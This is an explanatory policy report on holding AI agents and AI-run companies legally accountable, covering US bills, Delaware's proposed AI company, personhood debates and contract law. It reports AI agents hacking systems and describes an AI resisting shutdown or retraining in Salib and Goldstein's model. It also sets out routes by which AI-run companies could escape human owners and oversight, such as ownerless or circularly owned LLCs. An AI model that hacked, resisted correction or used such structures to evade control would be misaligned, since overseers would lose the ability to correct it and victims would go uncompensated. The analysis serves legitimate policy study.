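At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack. He said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession. The substitution matters because American law can attribute an employee's crime, including his intent, to the company, but has no settled way of finding intent in software.

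Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks the statute may reach further than Bailey believes. He argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim not to have known that this might happen. But the statute seems to require a company to know that its agents are breaking into a particular computer, not just that they sometimes break into computers.

The day after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions:

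- An *operator* would fall under the hacking statute if it knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- A *developer* would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

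Recklessness usually means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. In MeriTalk's summary of the operator's offence, the agent acts recklessly, so courts would have to work out how software can disregard a risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley applied the word to people, writing that users would be liable for deploying agents recklessly and companies for designing them recklessly. "Had reason to know" is a lower standard than recklessness because it depends on what a competent developer would have realised, even if this developer did not.

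Suppose a shipping firm's AI agent breaks into a port's booking system to get an earlier slot. Prosecutors would have a good case against the firm if its manager had seen the agent guessing passwords on another site a week before and left it running. They would also have a good case against the developer if its own tests had shown the agent hacking and it had released the agent without safeguards. If neither company had any warning, the Act would probably not make either one liable.

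The Act would give operators and developers a reason to restrict the agent's access, but it would not itself take any power away from the agent. It therefore depends on their ability to restrict that access. Hawley predicted at the hearing that AI companies would pay more attention to training if they knew they were liable. This is plausible, but it is a prediction by the bill's sponsor.

By early December 2026, the Act had not become law. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. On November 18, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring listed the Act among the proposals facing the Congress that convenes in January. If the Act does not pass before then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

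Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is too few to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a related House bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

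Victims still have remedies in the meantime. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that they can sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent. They may also be able to sue under product liability law, which covers defective goods. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot go forward.

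Dickinson Wright also describes two suits against OpenAI over its agents and products. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting that suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general sued the company and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as an individual defendant.

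### Terms that make the customer responsible

Contracts are shifting some of this responsibility from AI suppliers to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI suppliers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

A contract binds only the parties who agree to it, so the port could still sue the developer even if the shipping firm had accepted such terms. The terms may stop the firm from recovering its own losses from the developer. If they also include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the other party, the developer could ask the firm to repay whatever the port had won. But a contract cannot transfer criminal liability, since nobody can serve another person's sentence.

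Suppliers have a reasonable argument for these terms. The customer chooses the task and grants the account permissions, and a developer with a million customers cannot know that one of them has given its agent a password to a port. But only the developer can retrain the model, and it may be the only party that has seen how the model behaved in tests. If the customer bears every loss, the developer has less reason to fix faults the customer cannot see or repair. On paper, at least, the AI Agent Accountability Act would divide responsibility more sensibly, because it would judge operators on how they run agents and developers on their safeguards.

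Congress has also considered limiting such terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a separate bill that would make both developers and deployers liable for harm, includes provisions on "unconscionable liability limitations".

### A company with too little money

Winning a lawsuit does not help a victim much if the defendant cannot pay. Suppose Fiona sets up a company with $100,000 of capital and lets an AI agent run it. The agent causes $10 million of harm, spread equally among 100 people, so each loses $100,000. Limited liability protects the rest of Fiona's wealth. If nobody else is liable, each person recovers $1,000, or 1 percent of the loss.

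It also weakens Fiona's incentive to be careful. Suppose she can save $50,000 a year by not checking the agent's permissions, and this creates a 1 percent annual chance of the $10 million harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, twice the saving. But the company can lose only its $100,000, so the expected cost to Fiona is $1,000 a year, and she gains financially by skipping the checks.

The table shows what happens under different rules. It assumes that Fiona cares only about money and has $3 million outside the company. It also assumes that the insurer can see whether she does the checks and, if she doesn't, charges her a premium equal to its expected payout.

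| Rule | Share of the harm that victims recover | Fiona's expected yearly cost of skipping the checks | Does skipping them pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's $100,000 only | 1% | $1,000 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance of $5 million | 51% | $51,000 | No, narrowly |
| Minimum capital of $2 million | 20% | $20,000 | Yes |
| Owner liability | 31% | $31,000 | Yes |
| All three rules together | 100% | $100,000 | No |

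Insurance has the largest effect in this example, but how much it changes Fiona's behaviour depends entirely on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not she does the checks, the victims still recover 51 percent, but Fiona has almost no reason to be careful. An insurer that inspects the agent's permissions before covering the company becomes another gatekeeper.

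A capital rule works only if the money is still in the company when the harm occurs. Skipping the checks would stay profitable unless the required minimum exceeded $5 million, and a rule that strict would also keep out careful companies with little money. Under owner liability, how much victims can recover depends on the owner's wealth. If the owner were a corporation worth $1 billion rather than Fiona, the victims could recover everything.

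The developer could also have to pay if its own fault contributed to the harm. The "solely responsible" clause would then give it little protection, because an indemnity from Fiona's company is worth at most $100,000. In its *AI Liability Report* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for more research into combining approaches to liability. The arithmetic above supports that, since no single rule in the table fully compensates the victims.

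### Milei and Harari on AI-run companies

The rival proposal is to let the law act directly on the AI-run entity. On June 3, 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, argued in the Financial Times for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own and run, with human shareholders optional. Milei had sent a draft bill to Argentina's Congress a few days earlier. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley writes in Daily Maverick that Milei presented the idea as the heir to the limited liability company, which Milei credits to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. To attract AI companies, Milei also promised to leave AI unregulated and keep corporate taxes low.

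The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal personhood would give AI agents a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Personhood would make a difference, because a system that could own property and make contracts itself would no longer depend on people who let it use their legal powers and can later refuse.

Harari's second argument was that nobody could be held accountable when things went wrong. Prison is the ultimate deterrent for a human executive, but it does not deter software. He also warned that a country granting this status could become an "AI-state", whose inhabitants might be governed by non-human corporations. He too cited the Dutch East India Company, but his example was Batavia, now Jakarta, whose people the company ruled for its own profit.

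Milei answered in a statement from his office that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because it would bring them inside the legal system. Authorities could monitor them, fine them, disable them, withdraw their certification, seize their assets or dissolve them. He dismissed the comparison with the *Terminator* films and noted that Harari had praised limited liability in his book *Sapiens*.

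Sidley distrusts Milei's deregulation but agrees with him about accountability. If an unnamed agent empties an account, he argues, there is nobody to summon, fine or shut down, so personhood would restrain agents rather than give them rights. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, sides with Harari and thinks agents should have no more rights than a laptop.

The law deters ordinary companies mainly through people, so Harari's point about prison can still hold even though those companies cannot go to prison either. Managers fear prosecution, and shareholders lose money when the company pays a fine. A company with neither managers nor human shareholders has nobody to deter in these ways, and a fine only reduces its bank balance.

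Some sanctions on Milei's list, such as disabling a system or seizing its money, do not depend on fear and work whatever the system's goals are. However, authorities can do both without making software a legal person, by ordering a hosting company to shut down a server or a bank to freeze the operator's account. Personhood would add a registered name and a pool of assets, which help most where an agent has no identifiable owner. Milei's proposal would also create more companies without human owners.

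Another weakness of dissolution is that it ends only the company's legal existence, so the program that ran the company can go on to run another. To prevent this, a regulator would have to stop the program or persuade banks and hosting companies to refuse its next company. Registration has a similar weakness, because an agent that can already rent servers through a borrowed account gains little from registering unless gatekeepers turn away unregistered agents.

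### Suing an AI agent like a ship

A more limited kind of personhood might avoid some of Harari's objections. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that a society can grant some parts of personhood without granting the rest. For example, an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without being able to vote, and could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

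The main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm. A court looking for a responsible person finds nobody. The same could happen with an agent built from open-source code that hundreds of people around the world contributed to.

Leibo and colleagues propose borrowing from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a claimant can ask a court to arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not come forward and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. In the same way, a court could seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. This requires what they call addressability, which means people can identify the agent, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A public register or a cryptographic identity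 might provide that.

Alexander and colleagues see such suits as a way to reach absent owners, and they reject the legal half of this comparison. They note that *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) was nominally against the wine, but that the law gave the casks no standing. If they are right, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money without treating the agent as a person, which weakens the argument for personhood but not the argument for seizure.

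Seizure may work less well against software than against a ship or money in a bank. A ship is expensive, hard to copy and has to enter a port eventually, and a bank can obey a court order. If an agent's code is freely available, seizing one copy leaves all the others running, and a court could hardly raise $10 million by selling something that anyone can download.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

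A different argument for giving AI systems legal powers is that owning property would give them something to lose. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make this case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024. Their argument concerns future systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals conflict with people's.

They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People might attack by switching the system off or retraining it, and the system would attack by depriving people of the power to do that. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3.

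A promise not to attack does not solve the problem, because nobody could enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also think that a right not to be harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. People and AI systems could then make many small, low-risk exchanges, and an attack would end this trade.

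Suppose long-term trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side, while the other payoffs stay the same. Keeping the peace is now the best response to a peaceful opponent, but attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so trust matters. With these numbers, a side should keep the peace if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will.

The argument assumes that the system plans ahead and compares the consequences of its choices, and that people can offer it something worth more than what it could take by force. If a system becomes capable enough to win easily, the payoff from attacking may rise above 6, and trade would then no longer protect anyone. Courts would also have to enforce the system's rights against people, including those who fear it, and the system would have to expect them to keep doing so.

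That last assumption conflicts with using legal status as a means of control. Alexander and Simon (2026) observe in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that a state can dissolve the companies it creates, so an AI-run company already has a legal off-switch. But a system has less reason to rely on rights that a government can remove at will. Alexander and Simon suggest that when a system's survival is at stake, rights that no state can revoke may be the only ones that reliably secure its cooperation.

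They argue that even a system with such rights could be subject to a compulsory off-switch. Suspending it while preserving its data and current state would be reversible, so courts could treat suspension like quarantine or pretrial detention. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They do not propose these rights for present systems or recommend building systems that would qualify for them.

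### Missing owners, empty accounts and systems that ignore sanctions

Holding people liable fails if nobody can find them. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name a representative to receive legal papers before offering an AI system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This would help against a company that wants American customers, but not against someone who puts an agent on a rented server under a false name and disappears. Giving the agent legal status would not help the victims either, unless a court could find money that the agent controlled.

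An owner who can be found may be unable to pay. Criminal liability can still deter people who have no money to lose, because they could go to prison. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison for the damage their products do. But prosecutors would still have to prove fault, which is difficult when an agent does something nobody expected. A separate legal status can leave victims worse off, because it may shield an owner who would otherwise be liable. Lawmakers would have to combine it with insurance or capital rules to avoid repeating Fiona's case on a larger scale.

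Sanctions on the system itself also work only if they change its behaviour. An agent whose only goal is to finish a task by this evening loses nothing from a fine next year. Salib and Goldstein's argument may apply to a future system that accumulates property, but not to this agent. Authorities can stop it by cutting off its accounts or servers, but only if they find it in time. OpenAI did not identify its own agents until the attack on Hugging Face was over.

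Both kinds of accountability also apply only when someone has broken a rule. If a finance minister adopts a tax rate that an AI system recommended and it turns out to be a mistake, there is usually nobody to sue. Voters can remove the minister, but her successor may consult the same system.

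## Whether a company can give an AI system legal powers

A company has the legal powers that an AI system lacks. If the law lets software decide how a company uses those powers, an AI system could use them without having any of its own.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that US law already allows a company to give an AI system legal powers. He developed the argument in several later works, including the book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021). His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, are normally not personally liable for its debts. Bayern thinks legislatures unintentionally made this possible by letting an LLC's founders write most of its internal rules.

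### Bayern's route through the LLC

Members set an LLC's internal rules in an operating agreement, which courts enforce much as they enforce other contracts. Bayern's first step is to write an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a particular program's output. Contracts often tie duties to something outside the contract. A lease, for example, may raise the rent whenever a published price index rises. A program's output can play the same role as the index.

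Suppose Grace forms an LLC, puts $50,000 into it and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to buy whatever lawful investments her AI agent chooses. The company owns the money and is the party to every contract. Grace is still the only member, so she can change the agreement at any time.

The second step removes Grace, and Bayern describes two ways to do it:

- *No members.* Grace withdraws from the company after signing the agreement. The agreement stays in force, and no member is left to change it.
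- *Circular ownership.* Grace forms two companies, Ash LLC and Birch LLC, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, but no human being owns either of them, even indirectly.

If either method works, it weakens the argument that an AI system cannot protect what it holds. Ben could no longer keep the agent's money without risk, because it would belong to a company that could sue him. American courts generally do not let a company appear without a lawyer, so the company would still need one who would accept instructions from a program.

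### Objections to a company without people

Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has no members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, does so after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. The model law lists the rules that founders cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. This reading is plausible, but it does not help in a state that makes membership compulsory, where the founder would have to use circular ownership.

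Courts might reject such a company even if the statute's wording permits it. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, rejected Bayern's theory in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replied to his critics that his argument does not depend on a single technique. For example, a founder could keep a human member but use the operating agreement to remove nearly all of that member's rights. A court that refused to recognise a company without members would have less reason to reject that one.

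No one needs a court's approval to set up either structure, so one could operate for years before a judge saw it. But an unpaid creditor or an injured stranger would probably bring the first case, and the judge would have little reason to read the statute generously for a company that no human owns.

Other countries require companies to involve more people. In 2017, Bayern and several European lawyers compared national laws in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. Switzerland requires a company's directors or managers to be human beings, and at least one person who can represent the company must live there. A court can intervene if a required post is empty. An AI agent could still tell a Swiss director what to do, but the director could refuse, and the company could not simply remove the post.

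The Swiss rules apply only to companies formed under Swiss law. Switzerland, like most American states, generally leaves a foreign company's internal affairs to the law under which it was formed. A country with strict rules can therefore end up dealing with a company that its own law would not have allowed.

### Moving to a more permissive place

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepts Bayern's legal argument but considers the result dangerous. He defines algorithmic entities as companies and other legal entities that no human controls. He expects them to prosper first in crime and terrorism, partly because the threat of prison would not deter them. A company would also give a program an identity, letting it trade without revealing that it was a program.

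LoPucki doubts that governments could prevent software from running companies, because a company can move. Many American states let a company convert into a company of another state by filing documents, while keeping its property and contracts. If Ohio banned companies run by software, an Ohio LLC could become a Nevada one before the ban took effect.

Governments also compete for business registrations, which bring in fees and work for local lawyers. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), and is now considering a type of company that an AI agent would manage. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore" the idea, given its leading position. The investor Mark Cuban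 told governors who want revenue that "First to market makes a killing", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

The proposal's sponsors also appeal to competition. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, predict that AI-run business will move offshore if the United States doesn't accommodate it. LoPucki fears that the same pressure will leave no government able to maintain strict rules.

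Milei's "non-human corporation" would go further than Delaware's proposal, which requires every company of the new type to have an owner. If Argentina enacted it as he described, a founder would no longer need Bayern's workarounds to form a company without human owners.

### What governments know about who controls a company

LoPucki's third concern is that governments, particularly in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register. A Delaware LLC's founding certificate does not have to name its members.

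Congress tried to change this with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. The act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, but they don't have to name American owners.

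Under that rule, neither Grace's first LLC nor Ash and Birch would have to report anything to FinCEN. Even the original requirement would have been a poor way to find software, because the Act defines a beneficial owner as an individual. Grace's company would have reported Grace. Ash and Birch would have had no human owner to report, but investigators would still have had somebody to question, because the two companies would have had to name any individual who exercised substantial control and, as new companies, whoever filed their founding documents.

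### Delaware's draft bill

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft dated June 2, 2026, would explicitly allow AI-run companies by creating the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Each AIC would have exactly one member, which would appoint an AI agent as manager. The agent would run the business "without routine human supervision or intervention", but the company would own the assets, and claimants would sue the company rather than the agent.

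AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from particular rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for at most 24 months. A committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's attorney general and chief justice, would decide who could take part.

Under the draft, an applicant must name an individual as its contact with officials and swear that it can shut the AI agent down. The company must also give its registered agent, the firm that receives legal papers for it, the name of an individual who can act for the member. The secretary of state or her delegate could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the member was breaking the law or harming Delaware's interests.

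The general rules let an individual be a member, but the sandbox accepts applications only from entities such as companies and partnerships, and the applicant must serve as the member. The draft also allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and individuals do not count as entities. Read literally, this rule would stop an AIC from selling to consumers.

That would rule out a business like Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Quinn reports that its AI agent, Luna, sets prices, chooses stock and hires employees. The shop shows that a business can let an AI agent make such decisions without being a special type of company.

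The draft would settle how to find knowledge or intent in software, a question that troubles prosecutors in hacking cases. It presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended its acts and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. If an AIC's agent sent a supplier a false invoice, the supplier would not have to prove what the agent intended. These presumptions would not change the federal hacking statute.

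### Capital and the member's liability

The draft would require an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". This means it must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The secretary of state would set the minimum.

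Suppose she sets the minimum at $500,000 and an AIC has liabilities of $2 million. The company then needs more than $2.5 million in assets, including $500,000 in cash. The member cannot take money out if doing so would leave the company below that level.

Section 81-303 sets out when the member must pay for harm the company causes. By default, the member has ordinary limited liability. If the company was adequately capitalized when the harmful act took place, a claimant also cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the company was merely the member's instrument or acted as the member's agent.

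Even then, the member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to cover a member that should have known the law prohibited its conduct. The member is also liable if it allowed the company to do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. Another section preserves claims based on the member's own conduct, so a member that carelessly chose a dangerous agent might still face a negligence suit.

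Critics think these rules protect owners too much. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, described the likely result as "an overly generous liability shield", TechRadar reports. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that Delaware wants to shield anyone. She told Bloomberg Law, in remarks that WHYY quotes, that the state is trying to define who is liable.

The draft's text is less clear than either side suggests. Under a separate provision, the member "must make additional capital contributions" whenever the company needs them to stay adequately capitalized, and the company's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the AIC in the example has $2.6 million in assets and then becomes liable for $10 million of harm. Its liabilities rise to $12 million, so it needs more than $12.5 million in assets. Read literally, the draft would require the member to contribute over $9.9 million.

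Yet section 81-303 also provides that the member is not personally liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two provisions. If the duty to contribute prevailed, a wealthy member would have much less protection than Baker expects. If it did not, victims could recover only what the company already had, unless one of the exceptions applied.

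Neither reading helps victims much if the member is itself an LLC with little money. An applicant must prove at the outset that it is adequately capitalized, but the continuing duty applies only to the AIC's capital, and the draft does not require the applicant's owners to guarantee anything.

### Which of Bayern's routes the draft closes

The draft addresses both of Bayern's ways of removing the human owner. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, with no 90-day grace period, and the operating agreement cannot change this. A member that dissolves or goes bankrupt automatically loses its membership. No AIC may be a member of another AIC, so two AICs cannot own each other.

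| Bayern's route | What the draft does for AICs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An operating agreement that makes the company follow software | Permits it openly, with the AI agent as manager | The agreement might take away the member's power to dissolve the company at will |
| A company without members | Closes it | An ordinary LLC, to which the draft does not apply |
| Companies that own each other | Closes it for two AICs | A circle of one AIC and one ordinary LLC |

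The circular ownership in the last row is formally possible because an AIC's member may be an ordinary Delaware LLC. Suppose Grace owns Ash LLC, and Ash is the member of an AIC. If Ash admits the AIC as a member and Grace then withdraws, the two companies own each other. The draft does not expressly forbid this. But an AIC has only the powers it needs for its stated purpose, and those powers would probably not include owning its own parent. Officials could also dissolve the AIC if they found out.

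The first row also depends on officials. The draft lets a member dissolve the company whenever it chooses, but doesn't list that right among the rules an operating agreement cannot change, so an applicant could perhaps give it up in advance. The applicant would still have to keep the technical ability to shut down the agent, and the state could order it to use that ability.

These safeguards are strong while the sandbox lasts, but they don't cover an ordinary LLC whose owner never applies to join it. Someone who wants to hide an AI-run company has good reason not to apply.

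### Who may sue in the company's name

Public descriptions of the bill overstate the power its text gives the agent over lawsuits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction". Fasken likewise says the company litigates disputes as its AI directs, and WHYY reported in September that the agent itself could own assets and file lawsuits.

Under section 81-702, "only the member" may bring and maintain a case in the company's name to enforce its rights. The agent manages the company "except as provided in this chapter", and this is one of the exceptions. The company, not the agent, owns the assets.

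The difference matters if Ben keeps money that belongs to an AIC. The company has a claim against him, but if the member chooses not to bring it, the agent is almost as helpless as it would be without a company. Creditors might object if the company could no longer pay them, but they would be protecting their own interests.

A member could still follow the agent's advice on every lawsuit. The draft does not clearly forbid an operating agreement that requires the member to sue whenever the agent recommends it, but someone other than the agent would have to enforce that requirement too.

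### Comer's letter and the bill's status

On October 26, 2026, Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer about the proposal (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Comer feared that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also warned that hidden interests might use the rules to lock out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*.

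Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs", and set a deadline of November 9. Meyer noted that the letter had arrived just before an election and said he would wait for the "political winds" to die down. Comer will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

Norm Ai's role partly supports the complaint about secrecy. Its chief executive announced the proposal with the official who would run the sandbox, and the company leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez declined to answer WHYY's questions about the relationship. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) found that the state had paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. That is a small sum, but Norm Ai sells AI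 legal services and could gain customers if companies of this kind spread.

The draft would keep much of the trial private, because Delaware's Freedom of Information Act would not apply to the records participants submit to officials. The public could look up an AIC's name, purpose and member, but if the member were an LLC, the state's register might not show who owned that company.

Frank Burns, a Democratic state legislator, told Delaware Public Media that the liability protection would encourage companies to use riskier models. He also feared that Congress might take over company law, which would destroy Delaware's business of registering companies. A federal law of that kind would be the clearest answer to LoPucki's argument about competing states, since a company could not escape it by moving from Delaware to Nevada, although it could still move abroad.

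On November 19, Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill in Delaware's General Assembly. The legislature returns in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

### State laws that deny AI personhood

While Delaware considers AI-run companies, other states have passed laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (June 2026) names three such states and lists Tennessee's bill as pending. The post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts four, including Tennessee. The count of four is better supported, because Tennessee's bill became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

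The four laws work differently:

- Idaho's law of 2022 says that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. *Idaho Legislation* reproduces the text.
- North Dakota changed its legal definition of "person" in 2023 to leave out artificial intelligence.
- Utah's law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant AI legal personhood or recognise it.
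- Tennessee's law of 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code.

Oklahoma came close to joining them when its House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April 21. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few new AI rules.

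None of the four laws, on its face, stops an AI system from directing a company that people own. If Grace owns an Idaho LLC and lets an AI agent choose the company's suppliers, Idaho has granted personhood to the LLC but not to the agent. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, also kept companies within the definition of a person.

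The definitions could matter where another statute reserves a role for a "person". If a state's company law requires an LLC's manager to be a person, and the state's code excludes software from that term, an AI agent cannot formally hold the post. Delaware's bill addresses this problem by defining "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager.

A formal bar of this kind has little effect on influence, because a human manager can approve whatever the agent proposes. Aghion and Tirole described this gap between formal and real authority. In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the Tennessee bill's sponsors mentioned robots serving as chief executives among the developments that prompted it. Their law may keep a robot from holding that title where the office requires a person, but it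 does not govern whose advice a human chief executive follows.

It is harder to predict how these states would treat a Delaware AIC that did business there. States normally recognise each other's companies, and an AIC would be a company rather than a piece of software. But Idaho's saving clause covers entities that the state recognised before July 2022, when AICs did not exist. An Idaho court might have to decide whether an AIC was a company like any other or an AI system that had acquired personhood in the form of a company.

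### Ohio House Bill 469 and the "Manfred" claim

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than the four existing laws. It would bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts and serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, wants people to be liable for any misconduct by an AI system, however sophisticated it is. The Regulatory Review listed the bill as pending in June 2026, and it will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends in December.

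A ban on AI executives would prevent an Ohio company from appointing an agent as its manager in the way Delaware proposes. It would have less effect on Bayern's operating agreement, which requires the company to follow a program but gives the program no title. A court might treat the program as an executive anyway, but it would then have to decide how much advice a human manager could accept before the program was running the company. The acceptance rate alone might not settle this, since a manager could accept 95 of an agent's 100 recommendations out of laziness or because they were good.

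The bill would at least require a person to sign for each decision. If Grace has to sign a contract that her agent negotiated, she has a chance to read it, and a claimant can later ask her whether she did. This could be a serious check at a company that makes three large purchases a year. If the company made 3,000 small purchases a day, Grace would have to approve them in bulk or stop using the agent for that work.

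ClawBank, an AI vendor, claims that its agent "Manfred" has already formed an LLC, also in Ohio. An agent may well be able to fill in and submit the forms, as a clerk at a law firm does. But the legal significance of the filing depends on whose authority the agent used, and the vendor has an obvious interest in describing the agent as the founder.

The paperwork would be better evidence than the announcement. Somebody with authority to form the company must sign an Ohio filing, which must also appoint an agent in the state to receive legal papers. The Internal Revenue Service also requires an application for a company's tax number to name a "responsible party", who must normally be a human. If a ClawBank employee signed the filing and appeared on the tax application, Manfred did the clerical work for a company that a person formed. If only Manfred's name appeared on both, it would be unclear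 whether the LLC was valid.

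## Whether an AI system can make contracts and hold money

An AI agent can do business without a company of its own. It can, for example, order paper, accept the seller's terms and pay, as long as a person or company takes responsibility for the order. This fits easily within contract law. Holding money is harder, because a bank has to know whose money it is.

### Contracts made by software

People were making contracts through machines long before AI agents existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to a London car park. Lord Denning held that the driver had a contract with the car park's owner, although no employee had dealt with him. Courts generally consider what each side's conduct would convey to a reasonable person, and the owner had put the machine there to admit customers.

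In the United States, the main statute is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states to adopt. Every state except New York has done so, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Section 14 contains three rules, of which the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction* gives the first two and PocketLaw's *Automated transaction* gives all three:

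- Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.
- An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. For example, a shopper can do so by clicking a button that he knows, or has reason to know, will make the shop's software complete the sale.
- The terms of the contract depend on the ordinary law that applies to it, such as the law on the sale of goods.

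Under the federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, software can likewise form a contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

An AI agent that places an order does not become a party to the contract. Suppose Hana's AI agent orders ten boxes of paper for her small office from a stationer. The contract is between Hana and the stationer. The stationer can sue Hana for the price, and she can sue if the paper never arrives.

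### When an agent exceeds its instructions

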